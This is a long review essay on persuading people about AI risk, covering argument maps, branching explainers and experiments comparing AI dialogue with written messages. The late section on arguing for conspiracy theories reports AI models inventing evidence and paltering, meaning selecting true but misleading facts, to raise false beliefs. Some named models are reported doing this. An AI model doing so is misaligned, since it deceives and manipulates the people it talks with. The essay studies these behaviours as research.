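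Drawing the map also exposes gaps. The premises lead to a system that nobody can stop, but such a system might leave people alone. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the system would not leave people alone. The mapper adds this in a box with a dashed border to mark it as an unstated assumption. Two of the three open questions in Lawfare's review are doubts about premises 2 and 3. The third, about what happens before the first superhuman system exists, has no box yet, and a fair mapper would add one.

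### Maps in the classroom

Cullen's team taught argument mapping in a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students worked in small groups to map excerpts from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". They also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback. The team compared the 105 students who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017 with 56 other first-year students, most of whom had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place.

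Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the control students got 0.5 more. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and low scorers tend to improve more on a second attempt. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar students' advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

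A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a lecture course. The seminar students scored 7.5 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the lecture students, and their essays were more accurate and better structured.

But the team could not assign students at random, and the control students had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might have come from intensive practice and feedback more than from the diagrams.

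*Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) found that diagrams also helped first-year college students write better arguments. Reboot Foundation's *Can Software Help People Build Better Arguments?* describes a research review in which mapping sometimes had two or three times the effect of an ordinary critical thinking course. Such figures warrant caution because most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen's team considers unreliable. When researchers gave students both that test and the LSAT, the effect on the LSAT was only a third as large.

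All these studies measured skill in reasoning or writing. Cullen and colleagues did not report whether anyone who mapped Thomson's essay changed their mind about abortion, and a student could have understood the argument much better and still rejected it. Someone who maps the case for AI risk could become more convinced by it or discover its weakest premise. The students also drew the maps themselves over several months, so their results are a poor guide to how a finished map affects a website visitor who looks at it for two minutes.

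### Choosing an objection or reading every answer

A branching explainer can contain the same claims as a map, but readers see only the answers they pick. The closest experimental tests of this format used two chatbots whose answers people had written in advance. Users chose questions from a menu and could not type their own.

*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot on the topic of genetically modified (GM) food. One group read a short description of GM organisms, a second read that scientists agree they are safe, a third used the chatbot to choose among answers to common objections, and a fourth saw all the objections and answers at once.

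Reading about the scientific consensus made people more positive about GM organisms than the short description did, and reading answers to objections made them much more positive. But there was no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the full list.

Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, found that for three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone opened an answer was how negative they had been on that point. Choosing answers relevant to their own doubts still gave people no advantage over those who had read the full list. The people with the full list also spent longer reading on average, and reading time helped to explain the change in attitudes.

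Participants with the most negative views of GM food changed their views most. That is encouraging for anyone writing for sceptics, although these participants' views also had the most room to become more positive.

Altay, Hacquin and colleagues, in *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact*, tested the second chatbot in France. It answered 51 common questions about Covid-19 vaccines. The team chose the questions partly from surveys of why people hesitate, and vaccine specialists approved the answers, according to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reports that after a few minutes with the chatbot, the number of participants with positive views of vaccination rose by 37% and the number refusing a vaccine fell by 20%.

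These are relative changes, which look larger than changes in percentage points. The share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell 7 points, from 36% to 29%. That is still a substantial drop, and the control group's attitudes barely changed.

But the control group had read only 90 words from a government website. The chatbot's users got far more information, spent longer with it and could ask why they should trust it. Any of these differences could explain the result, even if choosing the questions had no benefit.

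Brand and Stafford designed an experiment to separate choice from the other differences. In May 2021, they recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against Covid-19 vaccines or neutral about them. They turned the French material into 20 written dialogues of 200 to 500 words, grouped into five topics, such as whether the vaccines were safe and whether scientists had rushed them. Everyone first read who had written the material and that the researchers had no links to drug companies. Each participant then read four dialogues on different topics. Half chose theirs, and the other half got theirs at random.

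The share who would refuse a vaccine fell from 54% to 47% among the people who chose, and from 53% to 42% among those who got random dialogues. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but it goes against the idea that choice helps. Even at the top of Brand and Stafford's 89% credible interval (the range that has an 89% probability of containing the true value, given their model), choosing would have raised the odds of becoming more willing to get vaccinated by only about 15%. Attitudes to the vaccines improved about equally in both groups, and neither group found the material clearly more engaging.

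In both experiments, letting people choose their objection did no better than giving them answers without a choice. This counts against the idea that conversation persuades mainly because the other person answers your particular objection. It fits better with the explanation that conversations deliver more relevant information.

This result calls for caution. The random dialogues were still somewhat relevant, because they all answered common worries and covered four of the five topics. Each reader therefore had an 80% chance of getting something on the topic that bothered them most, if not on their exact question. Choosing from a menu also tailors the argument less closely than talking to someone who can respond to what you have just said. Brand and Stafford had no group that read nothing about vaccines, so their results compare the two ways of reading but can't show how much of the fall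 in refusals the dialogues caused.

Reading time is the other candidate. The median participant in the British experiment spent four minutes on the dialogues. Attitudes improved more among people who spent longer, but intentions to get vaccinated did not. Altay's team had also found a stronger effect among people who spent the most time with the vaccine chatbot.

But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to read for longer. People who are already wavering may read more carefully and also be easier to persuade, so making others read for longer would achieve little. O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that messages with more evidence are more persuasive is a stronger reason to think that the amount of material matters, because it comes from comparing versions of a message.

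### Links and comprehension

Readers of a branching explainer also have to navigate it. A long-standing worry is that hypertext (text with links that readers can follow in any order) is harder to understand than text that runs from beginning to end.

*The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* (Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the debate over whether links weaken comprehension. Deciding which link to follow takes up working memory, and jumping to a new page can interrupt a reader who is still piecing together the last one. Readers also can't easily see how much text there is or how it fits together, so they may get lost. The writer Nicholas Carr has argued that links therefore weaken comprehension. But one of the studies behind this argument used literary fiction converted into hypertext, which is a poor guide to how people read pages written for the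 web. In an earlier experiment, Fitzsimmons and colleagues found that blue links on a page resembling Wikipedia did not impair reading for people who were trying to understand the page.

The team then tested skimming and navigation by tracking people's eyes as they read edited Wikipedia articles. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, so if that difference disappears, they are probably not processing the words fully. When 32 participants skimmed articles without being able to click, the difference remained for linked words but disappeared for unlinked ones. In a second experiment, participants could click through to other pages, and the difference disappeared for unlinked words even when participants were supposed to be reading for comprehension.

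One weakness of the first experiment is that everyone skimmed in the second half, when they may have been tired. The articles were also on neutral topics and did not try to persuade. Still, the results suggest that people who navigate by links pay less attention to the text between the links. They may miss little of importance in an encyclopedia article, but in an argument they could miss a premise.

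Layout also influences which arguments people open first. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* reanalyses experiments in which 349 participants saw six buttons, each leading to an argument for or against online courses or learning on mobile devices. About 86% clicked the leftmost button first, whether it led to the most extreme argument for or against. The GM food experiment shows that people can choose according to their doubts, but the first objection visitors click in an explainer may not be the one that bothers them most.

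### Explainers about AI risk

The five chapters of Lukas Trötzmüller and Vael Gates's interactive guide cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, the incentives AI systems might have, how AI could be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. The last page shows readers how their answers compare with the average visitor's. These answers are a useful record of which arguments visitors find plausible, but without a control group they are not evidence that the guide changed anyone's mind.

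AISafety.info works more like an encyclopedia. Its funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, describes about 300 answers for all kinds of readers and a prototype chatbot that writes replies to less common questions. The site had 15,000 visitors in a month around the time of the application. The team planned A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors, to find out how to make the information easier to take in and share. These tests could be true experiments, but they would measure changes in belief only if the team also asked visitors what they believed.

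The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an online page of questions and answers for each chapter. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that readers should use these pages to look up particular questions rather than read them from end to end, because the book contains the whole core argument.

*Map of AI futures* combines a map with an explainer in an interactive flowchart. Readers enter a probability for each step and see the resulting chances of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes. A reader who finds each step likely but the conclusion absurd will notice the conflict, which separate answers would not reveal.

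No published study appears to have tested any of these four explainers against a control group, so the case for the format depends on the vaccine and GM food experiments and on how closely AI risk resembles those subjects.

The main argument for branching is that people can see the answer to their own doubt without reading everything else. Showing people every answer worked for GM food, where there were only a few. If AISafety.info's 300 answers averaged 300 words, reading them all would take about six hours. Four picked at random would probably be a poor introduction, whereas Brand and Stafford's four random dialogues covered most of their subject. So readers of a large site have to choose what to read, or an editor has to choose for them.

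The main argument against it is that readers can skip premises. In its funding application, AISafety.info's team worries about convincing people that AI will be powerful without also convincing them that alignment is hard. On the map above, these readers would have accepted premise 1 without opening premise 2. They might then conclude that their own country or company should build the technology first.

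The online pages for the Yudkowsky and Soares book have a similar gap for anyone who arrives without the book. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists questions it leaves out because the book covers them, including what motive an AI would have for wiping people out and why it wouldn't just leave them alone. The second question concerns the premise left unstated on the map. Leaving it to the book makes sense for someone who has read the chapter, but a sceptic who follows a link from an online argument will not find the answer on the page.

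Almost everyone in 2021 already knew the basic reason for getting vaccinated, so answering one worry could be enough to change a decision. But a newcomer to AI risk has to accept several unfamiliar claims, and answering a worry about the off switch will achieve little if they don't see why a machine would have goals. Branching is therefore likely to suit people who know the argument and have one remaining doubt, while newcomers may do better with a linear introduction first. The vaccine answers could also draw on large trials and broad scientific agreement. Experts disagree about AI risk, so even a well-written answer may leave a reasonable person unconvinced.

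A menu of objections can also give readers new doubts. Someone who sees ten objections and opens two answers has read eight objections without a reply. P(doom) fell in the AI Impacts poll that listed counterarguments without replies. An explainer could reduce this risk by putting a one-sentence reply beside each objection, with a link to the full answer.

Readers may also leave before they have seen enough. One visitor quoted in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* complained that open answers piled up on the screen, with no way to tell which question each had come from, and called the design "pretty demotivating". Participants in Altay's and Brand and Stafford's experiments had more reason to finish because they had signed up for a study. If choosing their own questions keeps ordinary visitors reading longer, branching could be worthwhile even though it had no advantage in those experiments.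 The opposite is also possible, since readers may stop once they have the answer to one question.

An existing site could test this with a method called yoking. Some visitors would choose their own answers, and each would be paired with another visitor who got the same answers in the same order without choosing. A third group would read a linear essay containing the core argument, and a fourth would read about an unrelated topic. The researchers would need to collect email addresses at the start and survey everyone who arrived, including people who left after one answer.

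## Randomized comparisons of AI conversation with written messages

People who picked answers from a chatbot's menu changed their minds about vaccines and GM food no more than people who had no choice about what they read. AI dialogues don't depend on prewritten answers, so they allow a better test of whether conversation persuades people more than written messages do.

### The method, tried on conspiracy theories

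Costello, Pennycook and Rand set out the basic method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They chose conspiracy theories because many psychologists regarded belief in them as a prime example of resistance to evidence.

Each participant first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. It had the participant's explanation and rating from the start, so it could respond directly to the evidence they had given. The participant then rated the statement again.

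A control group talked with the AI about a neutral topic. The team had kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and some of them would have given a higher number than usual the first time and a lower one the second, whatever happened in between (regression to the mean). The control group was there to measure the size of that drop.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment's dialogues, 27% of the treated believers were below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group. The reductions were still present two months later. Deep canvassers in Miami shifted a very different kind of attitude by about 10 points.

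But these experiments compared the conversation only with a chat about an irrelevant topic, so they could not show that the conversational format caused the effect. A single written reply containing the same rebuttals might have worked just as well.

### Removing one feature at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments designed to find out why the dialogues work. In the first, 1,290 American believers had either the original dialogue with GPT-4 or one of seven altered versions.

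| Version | Change from the original | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Open about its aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Earlier rating | Participants rated the theory before going into their evidence | 10.3 |
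| Simpler statement | The rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| No facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the original. Its reduction in belief, adjusted for starting beliefs, was 7.2 points smaller (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4).

Some of the other versions test why conversation might work. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that people will resist open persuasion, but telling participants the AI's aim made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. Friendliness does not seem essential, since the AI did just as well when its only job was to inform and it put much less effort into building rapport.

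The earlier rating and the simpler statement were checks on the measurement. In the original method, the statement people rate can include their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that they doubted that evidence, not the theory. But belief fell about as much when the statement left the evidence out.

In the version without facts, the AI could still say that the theory was false, but it had to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking and every other kind of reasoning. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. These had little effect. In the immigration canvassing experiments the pattern was reversed, and arguments without stories had no detectable effect.

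The difference probably comes from the kind of belief. A person who thinks the moon landing was fake usually has reasons, such as the way the flag seemed to fly, and explaining that a rod held it up addresses that reason, while a touching story doesn't. Prejudice depends less on such factual claims. A forecast about AI is closer to the belief about the moon landing, so this result suggests that arguments about AI risk need evidence more than they need stories.

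The AI did not fully follow the ban on reasoning. It told one believer in the Illuminati that running the world in secret would be like organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests who don't coordinate. This analogy is an argument, so some of the remaining 3.8 points may come from reasoning. Some is also likely to be ordinary drift, since belief in the control group of the second experiment fell by 1.4 points. Because the ban removed facts, sources and logic together, the experiment cannot show which of them people need most.

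The results for the other versions are less conclusive than they look, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Friendliness or the appearance of neutrality could still contribute two or three points, but the experiment makes it unlikely that either accounts for most of the effect.

### One message or three rounds

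The second experiment tested the effect of the conversation itself. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 903 believers to three groups. One had the three-round dialogue, this time with GPT-5.2. Another read a single message from the same model replying to the reasons they had given. The third talked about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, by 11.8 after the single message and by 1.4 in the control group. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a credible interval from 58% to 101%. Two more rounds of conversation therefore probably help a little, although the interval narrowly includes the possibility that they add nothing.

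About 5% of the dialogue group left before the final question, partly because of technical failures, compared with less than 1% of those who got a single message. If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the message's share would rise to about 82%.

An experiment on politics seems to contradict this. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some British participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a language model, while others talked with the same model. With GPT-4o, the message shifted opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and the conversation shifted it by 2.94 points more than the message. With GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. The team describes the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, not 41%. It says its results "conclusively demonstrate" that conversation has the larger immediate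 effect.

Most of the contradiction disappears when both results are on the same scale. In the politics results, a message moved people 6.1 points and a conversation moved them about 9, so the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. The proportion for GPT-4.5 is nearly the same, and both are well inside the range of 58% to 101% from the conspiracy experiment. The gaps in points are also similar, at 2.8 for conspiracy theories and 2.9 and 3.6 for politics. "Conversation is 52% more persuasive" and "one message keeps 79% of the effect" are both consistent with a conversation moving people about three points more than a message.

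A 200-word message was also a weak competitor for a nine-minute conversation, and the extra time and information could have produced the gap.

### Two experiments without a clear gap

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, made the arguments in the text and the conversation more alike. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on how far teachers should bring their political views into the classroom, with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against the position the participant already held, in one of four ways:

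- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background, such as their age, religion and party
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people find their own reasons to reconsider and added no arguments

Control groups read or chatted about board games.

The generic message, the tailored message and the conversation with arguments all worked about equally well. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The team had expected the motivational interview to do best and the generic message to do worst, but the motivational interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. A conversation that adds no new arguments seems to persuade people poorly, which fits the weak result of the conspiracy dialogues without facts.

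These experiments are weaker evidence against conversation than they appear. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If the generic message moved people by 3 points, and conversation were 41% to 52% more persuasive, the gap would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which they would probably have missed. Their result does count against conversation adding three points on every topic, because they should have detected a gap of that size.

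Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared AI conversation with both human conversation and written arguments. Americans first rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the country should reduce immigration. About 280 of them then chatted with GPT-4o, and a similar number chatted with another participant, who would earn a dollar for persuading them. A third group of similar size read a list of arguments, which the AI and the paid persuaders could also use.

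Walter had the unusual aim of reducing polarisation, so the persuaders tried to move people towards the middle of the scale, whichever side they started on. Text readers moved towards the middle most and people who talked with the AI moved somewhat less, but the three groups' final distances from the middle did not differ significantly. Walter writes in the abstract that all three treatments worked, but the change among people who talked with a human could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143).

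Participants enjoyed the AI chat most and felt it addressed their concerns best, yet it changed their views no more than the list did. This is further evidence against the idea that conversation persuades mainly by answering people's individual objections.

There was no untreated group, so some of the change in all three groups may have happened without any persuasion. Walter excluded everyone whose first answer was in the middle of the scale, so people who wavered between 3 and 4 took part only if they first answered 3. Some of them would have answered 4 the second time anyway. This should affect the three groups equally, so the comparison between them should still be fair.

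A bigger problem for applying the result to AI risk is that the list contained arguments on both sides of the immigration debate. Reading good arguments for both sides can naturally lead people to the middle, so the list was unusually well suited to moderating their views, an advantage that an essay arguing for one conclusion doesn't have.

### Whether information explains the gap

| Study | Topic | Participants | Written text | Conversation | Result |
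|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | British adults, in experiments with 29,560 and 19,812 people overall | 200 words for one side | Up to ten turns, nine minutes on average | Conversation ahead by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the participant believed | 903 Americans | One AI message replying to the participant's reasons | Three rounds | Text kept 79% of the effect (58% to 101%) |
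| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration, politics in schools | 1,862 and 1,819 Americans | One generic or tailored message, a few minutes at most | Six turns | No clear difference |
| Walter | Immigration | About 850 Americans | A list of arguments for both sides | Live chat with an AI or a paid person | No clear difference |

One explanation for this pattern is that conversation loses its advantage when the text carries the same relevant information. The clearest gap was between people who read 200 words and people who talked for nine minutes. There was no clear gap when the two formats made much the same arguments, or when the text contained all the material the persuaders could use. Walter's readers may even have had more to consider than the people in the AI chats, since the list had ten arguments and the median chat used four of them. The results for the vaccine and GM food chatbots also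 fit this explanation.

This is an inference from comparing separate experiments, which differ in topic, country and model. None of them varied how much information the text contained while keeping the conversation the same. The evidence that Argyle's team held the arguments constant is also limited. The team had a model summarise each text or conversation in one sentence and found the summaries similar across formats, but one-sentence summaries would look similar even if the conversation had contained three times as many facts.

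A rough calculation suggests that the number of facts explains only part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that the average conversation contained 5.6 claims. Even if the 200-word messages had contained no facts, 5.6 claims would account for about 1.7 points of a gap of roughly 3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, which would raise that figure. But part of the gap could also come from the extra time spent in conversation, or from hearing facts that answer one's own objections rather than someone else's.

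The concise conspiracy dialogues are consistent with this. The AI wrote 52% fewer words and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. Once people have a few facts that bear directly on their reasons for believing something, more facts may add little. If so, a text would have to include those facts to persuade as well as a conversation does, and its length would matter less.

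Researchers could test this by having an AI talk with one participant and then write an essay containing every fact and argument it used. A second participant with the same main objection would read that essay, and a third would read a general essay of the same length. If information explains the gap, the first essay should do as well as the conversation. If relevance to the reader's objection also matters, the general essay should do worse. Detecting a three-point difference between two groups would take about 1,100 people in each, or about 400 if people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

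### What this means for an essay on AI risk

None of these four studies was about AI risk. If their results carry over, a good essay should have most of an AI dialogue's effect on the people who read it. In the comparison least favourable to writing, a 200-word message still had two thirds of the conversation's effect. At that rate, an essay would change more minds in total if it had more than one and a half times as many readers as the dialogue had users. The number of people each format can attract and keep may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is per person.

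In the experiments, when the AI had to be brief, it mostly cut the friendly padding, kept the evidence, and persuaded people just as well. An essayist could do the same. An essay that relies on vivid scenarios and how frightened the experts are would resemble the version without facts, which did worst.

Tailoring is harder to copy in an essay, because the essayist doesn't know the reader's reasons. The single message in the conspiracy experiment replied to reasons the participant had just written down. The researchers could hardly have tested a generic message there, because every participant had named their own theory. The generic messages about immigration and schools did well, but most Americans already know what those debates are about. Newcomers to AI risk have more to ask about, so the advantage of conversation could be larger there than for the topics in these studies.

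As a compromise between the two formats, a website could ask readers for their main reason for doubting that AI is dangerous and have a language model write one reply. This is close to what readers of the single conspiracy message got.

The effect sizes are much less likely to hold for AI risk than the comparison between formats is. Against a conspiracy theory, an AI can often cite facts that settle the point, such as the temperature of the steel in the burning World Trade Center. No such fact can settle the argument about AI risk, so neither a dialogue nor an essay is likely to move P(doom) by 12 to 17 points.

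An AI that argues about the dangers of AI also has a problem with trust. In the conspiracy experiments, the dialogues had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, although they still worked on people with fairly low trust. One participant who was not persuaded explained that they had "zero trust in AI" and added, "This technology will kill us all." Failing to persuade this person would not matter much to a campaign about AI risk, since they already agree with it.

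## Why AI conversation persuades, and whether it favours true beliefs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

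| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
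| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they gained only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

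The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but these experiments took away much of what a canvasser relies on. They typed to strangers, could not paste in prepared answers, and could not start a reply while the other person was writing. So the result shows that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, not that a chatbot would beat a canvasser on the doorstep. Even by text, AI's lead was much smaller some months later.

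### Slower and shorter replies

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the team had another version of the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

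Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people because it can fit more facts into a conversation. The limits cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

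Yet the number of claims alone doesn't explain the tie. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made only about 4.6. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their facts more carefully, or people may persuade in ways that a count of claims doesn't capture. The team also changed length and speed together, so the 92-second waits could be part of what made the AI less persuasive.

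When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories in brief replies, it was not detectably less persuasive, probably in part because its replies were cut much less than in the policy experiment. Their AI still wrote 588 words per conversation, down from 1,226, and made 17.7 claims, down from 26.2. In the policy experiment, the limited AI wrote 350 words, down from roughly 1,900.

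For a rough estimate, suppose that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, and that the fall from 37 claims to 12 explains all 4.2 points the AI lost under the limits. A fall from 26.2 claims to 17.7 would then reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the brief conspiracy replies ran from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger, so the two results are only just compatible.

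The AI may also have needed fewer facts against conspiracy theories because believers had already told it their reasons. On a policy issue, many considerations could sway a person, and an AI that makes 37 claims is more likely to include one that does. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility. They also suggest that each claim might persuade people a little more, or that people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

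Their earlier experiments cast some doubt on whether knowing a person's reasons helps much. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of personalising the AI's arguments, including showing it the participant's own explanation of their starting view. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. But an AI that wasn't shown that explanation could still learn the person's reasons during the conversation, so the comparison may understate how much knowing them helps.

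### Arguing back

People may also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Participants thought they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

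In pilot studies, people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and so put less effort into defending their own view. This effect could be weaker for beliefs that people care about more than the timing of their exercise. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

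It is also unlikely to explain much of AI's lead over the debaters, since nobody told participants which kind of persuader they had. Long, instant replies might have a similar effect because they leave people less time to think of objections. If either explanation is right, some of AI's advantage comes from people scrutinising its arguments less, which makes them less likely to find out whether those arguments are sound.

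### Persuasion and accuracy

An argument can contain many factual claims that are false. In the 2025 experiments, telling the AI to provide information was the most persuasive of eight instructions. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use deep canvassing or to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the plain one.

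But the instruction to provide information also made the AI less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. (Across all the models and instructions, 81% of claims were accurate.)

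The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it knows. Once the team accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. The team also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Models can also persuade without becoming less accurate. When the team trained models to imitate successful conversations, their claims became 4.9 points more accurate and they persuaded people as well as before.

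That is reassuring when the persuader is careful with facts, but it doesn't protect people from one who isn't. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

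### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The most direct test of whether AI persuasion favours the truth is to have the same model argue for and against a false claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

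| Model and instructions | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. One participant started at 49% confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, and reached 99% after talking to standard GPT-4o, which invented evidence. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%. On average, corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

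The truth had a small advantage even when no rule required the AI to be accurate. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The AI could persuade many people that a theory had some merit, but it less often convinced them that the theory was true.

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard model without the instruction. It did this by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving out their context, a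 practice called paltering.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points when the model was supposed to raise it. So developers can build a model that resists promoting falsehoods, but not all of them do.

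The questions in these experiments had answers that a fact-checker could look up. A rule about accuracy helped the true side because most of the relevant facts supported it. The case for AI risk is a forecast, and someone can argue for or against it using only accurate facts. A chatbot that mentioned every incident of an AI misbehaving but none of the failed predictions of disaster would pass a fact-check and still mislead people, as would one that did the reverse. Advocates therefore can't treat persuading people as evidence that they are right.

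### A chatbot about AI risk

In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI could kill everyone. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Samin had noticed that people's questions usually show what information they are missing, and he wanted to automate supplying it.

After a reply, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46. The groups behind the chatbot, AIGSI × AISGF, later wrote on their website that "People are convinced" and described a result of this kind as users moving "nearly halfway" to a complete change of mind.

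The ratings can't support that. The scale mixes two questions, so a 5 could come from someone who found the answer fairly helpful but whose beliefs didn't change. It also can't show a backfire, because it has no numbers below 0 for people who came away less worried. At least one person gave a 0 because they were already convinced. Samin found it suspicious that some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, since the chatbot presumably hadn't changed their minds, but worried most that people who rate replies may not be typical of the chatbot's users.

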